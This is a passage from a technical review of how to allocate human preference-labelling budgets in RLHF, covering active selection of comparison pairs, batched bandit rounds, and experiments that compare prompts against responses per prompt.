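D-optimal design makes the margins on rare prompts seven times more precise but does not improve the average. To improve the average, a developer would label more of the rare prompts than random selection does, but far fewer than D-optimal design.

If the developer ignores p(1 − p), D-optimal design needs only the features, so the developer can choose every pair before any labels arrive. The practical version of Das and colleagues' algorithm also drops p(1 − p). With fixed features, its choices don't depend on the labels, so a developer could request all the labels in one round. The algorithm recalculates uncertainty only between batches, so a large batch may contain many similar pairs.

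### Spending more on near-ties

Both methods look at how uncertain a margin is, and not at whether the uncertainty leaves the winner in doubt. If the estimated margin is 3, give or take 1, the winner is clear. If it is 0.1, give or take 0.5, it isn't. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, therefore rank pairs by

remaining uncertainty = width of the uncertainty on either side − size of the estimated margin

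The values here are −2 and 0.4, so the next label goes to the second pair, although its margin is known more precisely.

Zhao and Jun show how many labels this can save in an example with d pairs that have no features in common. One pair has a small margin ε and the others have a margin of 1. Finding the winner takes about 1/ε² labels for the first pair and about one for each of the others. A method that equalises uncertainty uses 1/ε² labels on every pair, or d/ε² in total, while theirs needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

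They also designed a more elaborate algorithm that works in rounds and drops pairs once their winners are clear. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of one over the smallest margin, and is about six for a margin of 0.1. When margins are bounded, the main term of the algorithm's label count is within a constant factor of the minimum that any method needs. But standard confidence bounds don't hold for adaptively chosen data, so the algorithm ends by labelling all the selected pairs again, which doubles the number of labels used on them.

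The guarantee is for identifying the winner of every pair correctly, which is a stricter goal than training a good policy. In the example with 100 pairs, the near-tie uses about half of the 200 labels, although a mistake on it would lower the reward by only 0.1. Zhao and Jun acknowledge that the effect of a more accurate reward model on the final language model is an open question.

### Low regret versus a good training set

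An algorithm with low regret soon stops collecting useful data. The log T part of Wu and Liu's bound rises by only a quarter between 10,000 and 100,000 comparisons, so the algorithm must compare the best option with itself for most of the extra 90,000. These comparisons add no regret, but the feature difference is also zero, so the labels are random and carry no information.

Informative comparisons can have high regret. Deb and colleagues note that the most uncertain pair may consist of two poor answers, and if the judges are users, they may lose trust in the product. Their algorithm therefore keeps the quality of the better answer in each displayed pair, summed over all pairs, close to that of a trusted existing system. If a risky pair would break this rule, the algorithm shows the trusted system's answer alongside an informative alternative.

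A paid annotator charges the same for comparing two poor answers as for two good ones, so the developer cares about the policy's quality after labelling rather than during it. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) makes this distinction by measuring the policy's shortfall during training and regret only during deployment. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) counts labels separately from regret, and its algorithm requests a label only when its uncertainty about a pair is high.

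Regret bounds are still useful to a developer. If total regret is about √T, the average loss per comparison is about 1/√T, so a typical policy from the run must be good. But the bound doesn't account for the value of data about mediocre responses, which a reward model may need to score them correctly.

### When optimism compares the wrong responses

Another common way to explore is optimism, which means treating an uncertain option as if it were as good as the data allow. The learner finds out whether the option is poor by trying it. This is less reliable with comparisons, because a label gives information only about the difference between two rewards. Li and Yan (2025) proved in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that optimistic algorithms can keep comparing the wrong responses for an extremely long time.

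Their first example has a single prompt and three possible responses. Response 0 has a reward of 1, and responses 1 and 2 have a reward of 0. The algorithm, VPO, measures rewards relative to a fixed mixture that consists mostly of response 0. The first comparison leaves out response 0 with probability 4/9. When it does, the data don't rule out that responses 1 and 2 are far better than response 0, so the optimistic policy produces almost nothing else. VPO draws both responses in a pair from this policy, so annotators keep comparing 1 with 2, which gives no information about response 0.

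There is at least a 16% probability that the policy stays at least 0.5 below the best achievable value throughout exp(r_max/β)/2 comparisons, where r_max is the assumed range of rewards and β is the strength of the drift penalty. With r_max = 1, this is about 11,000 comparisons at β = 0.1 and more than 10²¹ at β = 0.02, a value that Li and Yan cite from InstructGPT.

Comparing each new response with one from the fixed starting policy doesn't always solve this. If the starting policy nearly always writes something terrible, the new response nearly always wins. Annotators then rarely compare the two good responses with each other, and the policy being trained can't learn which is better. The proven damage is smaller in this case, a shortfall of at least 0.01 with a probability of at least 1 in 64.

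Li and Yan solve this by comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. Both policies improve over training, which keeps the comparisons informative. Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, also found that pairing a newer policy with an older one balances exploration against performance. Li and Yan's regret bound is proportional to T^((β+1)/(β+2)), or about T^0.52 at β = 0.1, with no exponential factors. However, they proved it only for a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, and it grows with at least the square of the number of possible responses, which is astronomical for free text.

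Deliberate exploration may not be necessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves guarantees for sampling from the policy that looks best on current estimates, with no bonus for uncertainty. This works partly because the drift penalty keeps the best policy random, so any response the starting policy might write keeps some chance of appearing. That chance can be as small as exp(−r_max/β) times its original value, however, so the result need not conflict with Li and Yan's examples, where the waiting time is exponential in r_max/β.

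### Why fresh samples help

Most of these algorithms update after every label, which is impractical when each update means retraining a language model. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) instead divides the budget into T rounds of m comparisons each, for a total of m × T comparisons. At the start of each round, the developer trains a reward model on all the labels so far and derives a new policy from it. This policy, the main agent, writes one response to each of m prompts, and another policy, the enhancer, writes the other. Annotators then compare the two responses to each prompt.

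Sampling again improves coverage, because training moves the policy away from the responses that people have labelled. Xiong and colleagues cite work by Anthropic in which the average log ratio of the trained policy's probabilities to the starting policy's was more than 25. At a log ratio of 25, a typical response from the trained policy is about 70 billion times less likely under the starting policy, so no practical number of samples from the starting policy would include it. If the reward model overrates such responses, the policy drifts towards them, and only labels on newly sampled responses can correct the error.

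If the existing data already cover the important differences, the enhancer can be the starting policy. Otherwise, it should differ from the main agent where the reward model is most uncertain, but only as far as the expected information justifies. Developers roughly approximate this enhancer with methods such as using a model saved at another point in training, changing the level of randomness, or taking the best of several responses.

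Xiong and colleagues proved that, with d features, about d log d rounds are enough to bring one of the policies within ε of the best if each round has about d/(γ²ε²) comparisons, where γ is the smallest possible value of p(1 − p). The number of rounds depends on d because each round of very uncertain comparisons adds data in a poorly covered direction of the feature space, and this can happen only about d log d times. The policy that comes within ε of the best may not be the last one, so the developer also needs validation data to find it.

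These numbers are not useful for planning a budget. With ten features, margins of at most 1 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 36 rounds of about 26,000 comparisons each, even with the unknown constants left out. With 4,096 features, a common size for a language model's last layer, they give about 44,000 rounds. The theorem shows that fresh samples can make up for poor initial coverage, but not that so many rounds are necessary.

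### How many rounds are enough

*Batched Dueling Bandits* (Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan, 2022) studies a simpler setting with K fixed options and no prompts, where the learner can change its plan only between B rounds. T is again the total number of comparisons. The paper's basic algorithm compares every pair of options T^(1/B) times in the first round, then drops any option that has clearly lost to another. In each later round, it multiplies the number of comparisons per remaining pair by T^(1/B). With T = 10,000 and four rounds, it plans 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons per remaining pair, stopping once all 10,000 comparisons have been used.

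The small early rounds remove the worst options cheaply. An option may become clearly inferior in the middle of a round, but the learner can't act on this until the round ends. It therefore wastes up to T^(1/B) times as many comparisons as necessary. If one option beats all the others, regret is at most proportional to

K² × T^(1/B) × log(T × K² × B) / gap

where the gap is the smallest amount by which the winner's chance of beating a rival exceeds one half. The factor T^(1/B) falls quickly at first:

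| Rounds | T^(1/B) for 10,000 comparisons | T^(1/B) for 1,000,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 22 | 100 |
| 4 | 10 | 32 |
| 6 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 14 | 1.9 | 2.7 |

For 10,000 comparisons, going from two rounds to four cuts the T^(1/B) factor tenfold, and going from four to nine cuts it another 3.6-fold. With about log T rounds, which is nine here, the bound nearly matches the best one for a learner that updates after every comparison. Agarwal and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid the T^(1/B) factor on every problem, although their lower bound divides it by B². *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem* (2022) kept the number of rounds at about log T and reduced the main part of the regret from K² log T to K log T.

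Even fewer rounds are enough if regret of about √T is acceptable. After t comparisons, a good learner's regret is about 1/√t per comparison. If it keeps the same policy until comparison t′, the round adds regret of at most t′/√t. Setting this equal to √T gives t′ = √(T × t). For T = 10,000, the rounds can end after 100, 1,000, 3,162 and 5,623 comparisons. A fifth round can cover the remaining comparisons, with regret only a third above √T. The number of rounds grows very slowly with T, as log log T.

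A few rounds are usually enough for contextual bandits in which the learner sees a numerical reward instead of a winner. *Sequential Batch Learning in Finite-Action Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020) gives about log log T rounds for T steps when contexts are drawn at random from a fixed source. An adversary who chooses the contexts can force about √(dT) rounds, where d is the number of features, or 1,000 rounds for 100 features and 10,000 steps. A developer who draws prompts at random from a fixed pool is much closer to the random case. *Bypassing the Monster* (2020) extends the log log T result to general classes of reward functions, provided that the true function is in the class. In *Batched Neural Bandits* (2021), Gu, Karbasi and colleagues showed that a neural network learner can also match the regret of a fully sequential one with far fewer updates. These results suggest that a handful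 of rounds may be enough for preference data, but they don't prove it, because pairwise labels carry less information than numerical rewards.

### Which assumptions fail for language models

The bandit results on rounds assume that every option is available from the start, so extra rounds help only by reducing the comparisons wasted on poor options. In language-model training, a later round also adds responses that the earlier policy would almost never have generated. The T^(1/B) formula omits this benefit, which is the main one in Xiong and colleagues' account.

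The assumption of fixed, known features is another weak point. Training a language model changes its internal features, so uncertainty calculated from the old ones may no longer apply. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) works around this by taking the features from a frozen copy of the model, but its confidence guarantee still requires rewards to be linear in those features. Xiong and colleagues call uncertainty estimation for general neural networks an open problem and mention the disagreement among five separately trained reward models as a practical substitute.

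People's preferences may not fit the theory either. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes. No set of Bradley-Terry rewards can fit this pattern, and no response beats both others. Given enough comparisons, Agarwal and colleagues' basic algorithm could eliminate all three. Wu and Liu's algorithm looks for the option that beats the most rivals, which exists even when no option beats them all, but here all three are tied.

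Repeat labels are also less useful in practice than in theory. Zhao and Jun's method uses 1/ε² labels on a near-tie and needs them to be independent, but an annotator who sees the same pair again may just repeat the earlier answer.

Finally, the bounds do not include the cost of running a round. The best schedules also start with very small rounds, which are hard to use when labels arrive weekly. Splitting a budget of 10,000 comparisons into six equal batches would delay the first update until comparison 1,667, instead of comparison 100 in the √T schedule. This adds a lot of regret, because all 1,667 pairs come from an untrained policy. When paid annotators read those responses instead of users, the only real drawback is that the labels may provide little information about the responses a better policy would write.

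## Experiments on prompts versus responses per prompt

When prompts are free, the variance formulas favour new prompts over extra responses. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) supports the same choice for the unlabelled responses that a policy samples during reinforcement learning, as long as every response costs the same. In some experiments with preference labels, more responses per prompt produced better models, while in others, extra pairs on the same prompts added nothing. These experiments differed in what they held fixed and where the extra responses came from.

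### Two, three or four responses

*Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2024) fixed the number of labelled responses at 2N and compared N prompts with two responses each, 2N/3 prompts with three, and N/2 prompts with four. The prompts came from Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and harmlessness, which has two responses per prompt. Two older language models, Curie and Alpaca, generated the additional responses. A public reward model ranked all the responses, and its rankings replaced the original human choices.

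The team trained models in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate the top-ranked response and ignores the rest. Preference ranking optimization (PRO) also uses the rest of the ranking. It trains the model to favour the best response over all the others, then the second-best over those below it, and so on. A larger reward model scored the trained models' answers to test prompts:

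| Model and method | N | N prompts, 2 responses | 2N/3 prompts, 3 responses | N/2 prompts, 4 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, PRO | 24,000 | 53.78 | 54.67 | 55.30 |
| OPT-1.3B, PRO | 3,000 | 50.13 | 50.76 | 52.28 |
| OPT-1.3B, imitation | 24,000 | 52.63 | 54.18 | 55.06 |
| OPT-1.3B, imitation | 3,000 | 50.47 | 51.26 | 51.93 |
| LLaMA-7B, PRO | 24,000 | 55.16 | 55.89 | 57.50 |
| LLaMA-7B, PRO | 3,000 | 53.31 | 53.00 | 55.25 |
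| LLaMA-7B, imitation | 24,000 | 54.63 | 55.53 | 56.13 |
| LLaMA-7B, imitation | 3,000 | 53.80 | 53.74 | 55.05 |

Four responses per prompt did better than two in every row. Three did slightly worse than two in both LLaMA-7B rows with N = 3,000, but the team trained LLaMA-7B only once per setting, so these small differences may be noise. GPT-4, as a judge, also preferred the LLaMA-7B models trained with more responses per prompt.

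Song and colleagues concluded that adding responses per prompt helps more than adding prompts. They suggest that a few prompts are enough to bring out abilities a language model already has, while extra responses show more clearly what people prefer.

### The same experiment in other units

The three designs contain equal numbers of responses, but very different numbers of pairs. For N = 24,000, the budgets are as follows:

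| Unit | 24,000 prompts, 2 responses | 16,000 prompts, 3 responses | 12,000 prompts, 4 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 48,000 | 48,000 | 48,000 |
| Pairs with a known order | 24,000 | 48,000 | 72,000 |
| Comparisons needed, at most | 24,000 | 48,000 | 60,000 |
| Reading cost, 200-word prompts and 50-word responses | $15,840 | $12,320 | $10,560 |
| Reading cost, 20-word prompts and 300-word responses | $32,736 | $32,384 | $32,208 |

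The reading costs use the same Google Cloud rate as before and assume that annotators read each text once. The four-response design provides three times as many pairs as the two-response design. At $1 per comparison, it would cost up to $60,000 instead of $24,000. If annotators charged by the word and the prompts were long, it would cost a third less than the two-response design.

However, the additional pairs don't fully explain the result. In a stricter comparison using Song and colleagues' smaller datasets, OPT-1.3B scored 54.19 after PRO training on 3,000 prompts with four responses each and 53.78 after training on 24,000 prompts with two. The 3,000-prompt dataset has a quarter of the responses and three quarters of the pairs, and it needs at most 15,000 comparisons instead of 24,000. It also produced higher scores with imitation alone, with LLaMA-7B, and on separate tests of helpfulness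 and harmlessness.

Much of this advantage probably comes from a better top response. The best of four responses is usually better than the best of two, especially when different models wrote them. Imitation uses only the top-ranked response, yet when N was 24,000, going from two responses to four raised OPT-1.3B's score by 2.43 points with imitation and only 1.52 with PRO. A developer who samples all four responses from one policy may get less variety and a smaller gain.

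The choice of judges may also have inflated the scores. The reward model that ranked the training responses and the one that scored the results both came from the OpenAssistant project, so they may share preferences that people don't have. GPT-4's agreement makes it less likely that shared preferences explain the whole effect. A simulated labeller can also rank four responses as consistently as two, while people may be less consistent with four.

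New prompts helped too, but with diminishing returns. With two responses per prompt, doubling the number of prompts from 1,500 to 3,000 raised OPT-1.3B's score by 2.49 points under PRO. Doubling it from 12,000 to 24,000 added only 1.00. Song and colleagues attribute this to repetition among the prompts, which they measured as

prompt diversity = share of distinct two-token sequences × √(number of prompts)

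A token is a word or part of a word. For a given number of responses per prompt, scores rose almost linearly with this measure, which fitted the results much better than the number of prompts did. The team chose the square root by hand, so the formula describes this dataset and may not fit other datasets.

They also used the measure to choose new prompts. Starting with 6,000 prompts, they added another 6,000, either at random or by picking those that overlapped least with the existing ones. Picking by least overlap raised diversity from 18.86 to 19.75 and improved the score in five of six comparisons. The largest gain was 0.87 points, and the one loss was 0.44.

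### More pairs from the same responses

An experiment with the UltraFeedback dataset provides evidence against adding pairs without adding prompts. UltraFeedback has four responses to each prompt, all rated by an AI judge. In November 2024, a team training open language models built three datasets from the same 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts, with about 64,000, 180,000 and 383,000 pairs. The largest included nearly all six possible pairs for each prompt. After DPO training, average benchmark performance was about the same with 383,000 pairs as with 64,000, though scores fell slightly on tests of reading comprehension, school mathematics and chat. Performance improved on several benchmarks when the team enlarged a dataset with new prompts instead.

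Neither test held the number of pairs fixed, so neither directly compares two ways of spending the same budget. The extra UltraFeedback pairs also required no new labels, because the judge had already rated all the responses. The result shows that recombining existing ratings adds little, but not what would happen if annotators judged new responses to old prompts.

The choice of pairs may explain why the result differs from Song and colleagues' finding. The team usually paired the top-rated of four responses with a random lower-rated one. If the 64,000-pair dataset was built this way, its preferred responses were already the best of each four. Adding all the remaining pairs would then lower the average quality of the preferred responses, because among the six pairs from one prompt, the best response is preferred in three, the second-best in two and the third-best in one.

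Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, saw a similar pattern on a very small scale. They trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to continue Shakespeare's sonnets from the first three lines. In each training pair, Shakespeare's text was the preferred response and the model's attempt was the rejected one. Training on 65 pairs from 65 prompts raised chrF, which measures how closely a text matches the original in short sequences of characters, by 0.28. With five attempts per prompt, or 325 pairs, training never improved on the starting model.

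All five pairs for a prompt had the same preferred text, so the larger dataset added only new examples of what to avoid. This experiment also changed the total number of pairs. The gain of 0.28 is about equal to the standard deviation across repeated samples from the same model, and the test set had only 12 poems. The result is therefore weak evidence about larger models.

### Sampling many responses but labelling two

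A developer can sample many responses and still pay annotators for only one comparison per prompt. Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, developed a method for this called AEPO. The model writes up to 128 responses to a prompt, and software selects two that are typical of the whole set but different from each other. It chooses the pair, a and b, with the highest value of

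typicality of a + typicality of b − λ × similarity between a and b

The typicality of a response is its average similarity to the other samples, and λ sets how much variety counts. Suppose that a and b each have a typicality of 0.8 and a similarity to each other of 0.95, while c has a typicality of 0.7 and a similarity to a of 0.6. With λ = 0, the method picks a and b, which are almost the same answer. With λ = 1, the value of that pair drops to 0.65, and the method picks a and c, which have a value of 0.90.

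Jinnai and Honda compared AEPO with two other methods. One labels two random responses to every prompt. The other, West-of-N, is the version of best-of-N sampling that rejects the worst response. They fixed the number of labelled responses, so West-of-N used half the prompts when N was 4 and a quarter when N was 8. A reward model provided the labels, and DPO trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on them. The last three columns of this table show how often another reward model, Eurus, preferred the result to the starting model:

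| Method | Share of prompts used | Comparisons, relative to random pairs | AlpacaFarm | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random responses | All | 1 | 57.1% | 61.5% | 68.3% |
| Best and worst of four | Half | 2 | 58.2% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
| Best and worst of eight | A quarter | 2.5 | 58.0% | 63.0% | 64.2% |
| AEPO, λ = 1 | All | 1 | 60.3% | 62.1% | 71.6% |

This is a useful check on Song and colleagues' result because West-of-N produces only one pair per prompt. The four-response design therefore has half as many training pairs as the random design, rather than three times as many. It still did about as well or slightly better on all three datasets. But it would cost more if annotators charged per comparison, because finding the best and worst of four responses takes four comparisons.

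Reducing the number of prompts further was riskier. With eight responses per prompt, the win rate on harmlessness was four points below that of random pairs. With 128 responses on one sixty-fourth of the prompts, the win rate on AlpacaFarm was only 52.9%. Jinnai and Honda suggest that a model can learn helpfulness from a small number of very good responses but needs a wide variety of situations to learn harmlessness, though they didn't test this explanation separately. Under a second reward model, PairRM, eight responses had no advantage on helpfulness, so the benefit there is uncertain.

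AEPO did better than random pairs without more human work, though it required far more computation to generate responses. Its advantage depended on choosing varied responses. With λ = 0, which removes the reward for variety, its win rate on AlpacaFarm was 55.3%, below random selection. Its advantage was also smaller on helpfulness, where PairRM rated it slightly below random pairs.

With an unlimited budget, labelling every response would still have been better than AEPO. On AlpacaFarm, choosing the best and worst of 128 responses for every prompt gave a win rate of 67.3%, but it used 64 times as many labelled responses as AEPO.

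### Responses per prompt in reward-model test sets

The same choice arises when a developer builds a test set for reward models. The test set should predict which reward model will train the best policy. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied this with ten reward models, each trained with a different share of the labels reversed. They treated each model in turn as the true standard of quality and the other nine as imperfect copies of it.

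The team used each reward model to improve a policy, either by picking the best of several responses or by PPO training. They then measured the rank correlation between the reward models' accuracy on a test set and the quality of the resulting policies. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the reward models by accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by the quality of their policies.

With the same prompts, five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-several selection and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. These gains are smaller than the variation between random versions of the two-response test set. More responses also meant more labels, so the team ran two more tests with fixed budgets.

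When the total number of responses was fixed, adding responses per prompt generally worked better than adding prompts, although the advantage shrank as the test set grew. The advantage was weaker when the number of pairwise comparisons was fixed. It remained for best-of-several selection, but if the budget was small, it faded quickly as responses were added. There was no significant advantage for PPO.

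The test with a fixed number of comparisons also included labelling errors. A simulated annotator ranked the responses by comparing them two at a time, following a version of the Bradley-Terry formula. If two responses differed by one point of reward, it chose the better one 88% of the time. The weaker result could therefore come from the errors as well as the change of unit. Either way, a developer who pays per comparison has little reason to include many responses per prompt in a test set for PPO.

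### Newer experiments

Later work selects which pairs to label, rather than labeling just one pair or every pair. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats this as an experimental design problem, as D-optimal design does. The developer generates a larger pool of responses to each prompt, calculates which comparisons would most improve the final policy, and buys labels only for those. It shares AEPO's main idea that generating a response and paying someone to judge it are separate decisions.

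Other experiments are much larger but do not show how best to divide a budget between prompts and responses. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the labeller and trained smaller reward models on its choices. The main experiment kept 300 comparisons per prompt and increased the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000, which raised the total from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. This measures the value of adding prompts when each has many comparisons, but does not test whether 300,000 prompts with one comparison each would work better.

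The 2024 experiments used models that are now old, such as OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, so their exact scores are of little use for planning. The experiments also measured their budgets in different units, which affects how to interpret the results regardless of the model.

### Choosing and mixing prompts

The number of prompts is only a rough measure of breadth, because some prompts improve a model much more than others. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) favours prompts on which preferences between the model's responses vary widely, which produce larger updates in DPO. In one test, training on the 10% of human-annotated prompts with the highest variance gave better results than training on the full dataset. Selecting prompts this way reduces labelling costs only if a developer can estimate the variance before buying the labels, for example with an existing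 reward model.

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also recommends selecting harder prompts, but for the reinforcement learning stage, where the policy learns from automatic scores. Selecting prompts at this stage saves computation rather than annotators' time.

The mix of subjects also matters. For *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of open models, the Allen Institute for AI tested different mixes with the total fixed at 100,000 preference pairs. The team started with a nearly uniform random sample of its prompts, then replaced half of the sample with prompts from a single area, such as coding or mathematics, to see what each area contributed.

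Adding coding prompts lowered scores on coding tests. The team's explanation is that DPO learns from the difference between two responses, and two responses to a coding prompt may not differ in coding ability. The team used the results to design nine mixes by hand, and the final mix did better than random sampling. A developer who wants a better coding model should test new coding prompts in a small training run before buying labels for thousands of them.

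More pairs did not always help either. Performance on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, improved up to about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then levelled off or fell. Scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, were still rising at that point. The team tuned the size of the dataset and chose 150,000 pairs for its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, 200,000 for the 32-billion-parameter one, and 260,000 for its 7-billion-parameter chat model.

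The additional labels may still have contained useful information. Each run went through the data once, so a larger dataset also meant more training steps, and the team saw the decline as a sign of too much optimisation. The labels were also unusual because, in many pairs, a large model's response was marked as preferred over a much smaller model's without anyone comparing them. Human labels on the policy's own responses might continue to help for longer.

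Two other results support careful selection over quantity. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) combined parts of five public preference datasets, choosing pairs by prompt quality and difficulty, task type, and response scores. The combined dataset was 30% smaller than one of the originals but gave better results across 14 benchmarks. The best mix again depended on the task. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), adding 12 million unselected pairs to a small starting set barely improved the reward model, while adding carefully checked pairs improved it steadily.

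Those experiments selected examples from data that already had labels or automatic scores. Someone paying for new human labels has less information when choosing prompts, so the savings may be smaller. If enlarging a dataset doesn't improve results, that is also weak evidence about the value of covering more prompts when the new prompts repeat old ones or the new labels are poor.

### When each choice makes sense

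Extra responses per prompt are most useful when they yield a better preferred response and cost little to judge. The earlier cost formula suggests this is most likely in tasks with expensive prompts and short responses. The fixed-budget training experiments support going from two responses to four. The case for eight or more is much weaker because the budget then covers too few prompts.

New prompts are a better use of the budget than more responses per prompt when annotators charge for each comparison or when the model must handle many kinds of requests. They also help more if the existing set is small or repetitive. If the policy gives nearly the same answer every time, annotators will find little difference between additional samples.

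When computation is plentiful, a reasonable starting point is to use many prompts, sample many responses to each, and have annotators compare one carefully selected pair for each prompt. This keeps the prompt set broad and still uses the variety among the responses. Selecting the pair is a separate problem, and the best choice may depend on both the gap in quality between the responses and how different they are.

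The fixed-budget experiments all used reward models as labellers, so a developer planning a large human dataset should run a pilot. Annotators could rank four responses to each of 5,000 prompts, which takes at most 25,000 comparisons. The developer would then train one model on a single random pair from every prompt and another on the full rankings for 1,000 of the prompts, so that each dataset represents about 5,000 comparisons. Timing the annotators would also show how much a ranking of four costs compared with a single choice, and the developer could use that ratio to repeat the test with equal spending on each dataset.

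## Experiments on which pair to label

A developer who samples many responses to a prompt but pays for only one comparison has to choose which two to compare. AEPO picks two that are typical of the samples but different from each other. Most other methods use a predicted margin, which is the gap in quality a model predicts between two responses before anyone compares them. Some experiments got better results from labelling the pairs with the smallest predicted margins, and others from labelling those with the largest.

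### Small margins among one model's responses

In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already had some DPO training. Such a model can predict margins without a separate reward model, because DPO treats the change in a response's probability as its reward. Suppose training has made response A eight times as likely as before, and response B twice as likely. With β = 0.1, as in this experiment, the predicted margin is 0.1 × log(8/2), or 0.14, which gives A a 53% chance of winning.

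The model wrote eight responses to each prompt, which makes 28 possible pairs. The team selected one pair per prompt, either the pair with the smallest predicted margin, the pair with the largest, or the first two responses as a random baseline. The reward model PairRM labelled each selected pair. After another round of DPO, PairRM and GPT-4 separately judged the new model's answers against GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2.0. Pairs with the smallest margins gave the best results, followed by random pairs and then pairs with the largest margins. This order held across different numbers of labelled prompts.

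Selecting for small margins also worked better when choosing which prompts to label. In this test, each of 20,000 prompts had one random pair. Training on the 15,000 pairs with the smallest margins gave a better model than training on all 20,000, so adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins made the model worse. Adding the 5,000 pairs with the smallest margins to the other 15,000 raised the win rate significantly.

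Small-margin pairs kept their advantage over random pairs across three rounds of 5,000 labels each. Training on random pairs improved the model for one or two rounds before its win rate fell, while training on small-margin pairs improved it in every round.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the model is most uncertain about the pairs with small margins. PairRM's label matched the model's predicted winner on about 55% of the smallest-margin pairs and 63% of the largest-margin pairs, so labels on the smallest-margin pairs corrected the model more often. But 63% is also low, which suggests that many of the pairs with large predicted margins did not differ greatly in quality.

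### Large gaps in a pool of models

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with responses from 30 open models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Their system handles prompts in batches of 64 and repeats five steps:

1. Each of the 30 models writes a response to every prompt.
2. Twenty small networks, built on top of an existing reward model, score each response. The average is the predicted reward, and the spread of the scores measures its uncertainty.
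3. A selection method picks two of the 30 responses.
4. An AI judge rates both from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The response with the higher average becomes the preferred one.
5. The small networks train on all the labels so far, which improves the predictions for the next batch.

The team compared nine selection methods. Three came from research on dueling bandits. InfoMax picks the pair whose winner is most uncertain, while double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB select for strong responses. The team also designed two methods that select pairs with a large gap in reward. One of them, double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS), randomly samples plausible rewards and pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.

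DeltaUCB picks the pair of responses whose rewards could differ most, given the uncertainty in the predictions. Suppose response A has a predicted reward of 3 ± 0.5, B has 1 ± 1, and C has 0.5 ± 0.2. The gap between A and B could be as large as 3.5, and the gap between A and C only 3.2. DeltaUCB therefore picks A and B, although the expected gap between A and C is larger.

For each method, the team built a dataset of about 60,000 pairs from the UltraFeedback prompts. They used it to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. The policy gain in this table is the average improvement over the starting model on four benchmarks scored from 0 to 1. The reward-model gain is the improvement on RewardBench 2.

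| Selection method | Responses judged per prompt | Judge's score, preferred | Judge's score, rejected | Policy gain with DPO | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 4.52 | 3.56 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Best of four and a random other | 4 | 4.75 | 3.81 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 4.93 | 1.61 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Qwen 3 32B over Qwen 3 0.6B | 0 | 4.55 | 2.92 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
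| InfoMax | 2 | 3.67 | 3.16 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 4.86 | 4.58 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 4.86 | 4.68 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | 2 | 4.75 | 1.97 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 4.71 | 2.11 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB selected excellent responses but paired them with others that were nearly as good. DPO could learn little from such pairs, and the resulting policies were worse than those trained on random pairs. DRTS and DeltaUCB selected pairs with slightly weaker preferred responses and much weaker rejected ones, and policies trained on these pairs improved more than twice as much as those trained on random pairs.

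The methods rank differently for reward models. InfoMax was among the worst methods for DPO but came fourth here, and random pairs did nearly as well. Pairing responses from the two Qwen models was the best method for DPO but by far the worst for reward models. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, since all the responses came from the same two models.

With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better policies than 60,000 pairs from random selection, the best-of-four method or the bandit methods. At $1 per comparison, that saves at least $50,000. The saving was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match a full dataset built without active selection.

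These budgets include only the new labels. The system also generates 30 responses per prompt, and its predictions start from a reward model that others had already trained on preference data. A developer in a field without a good reward model might need many more labels before the predictions became useful.

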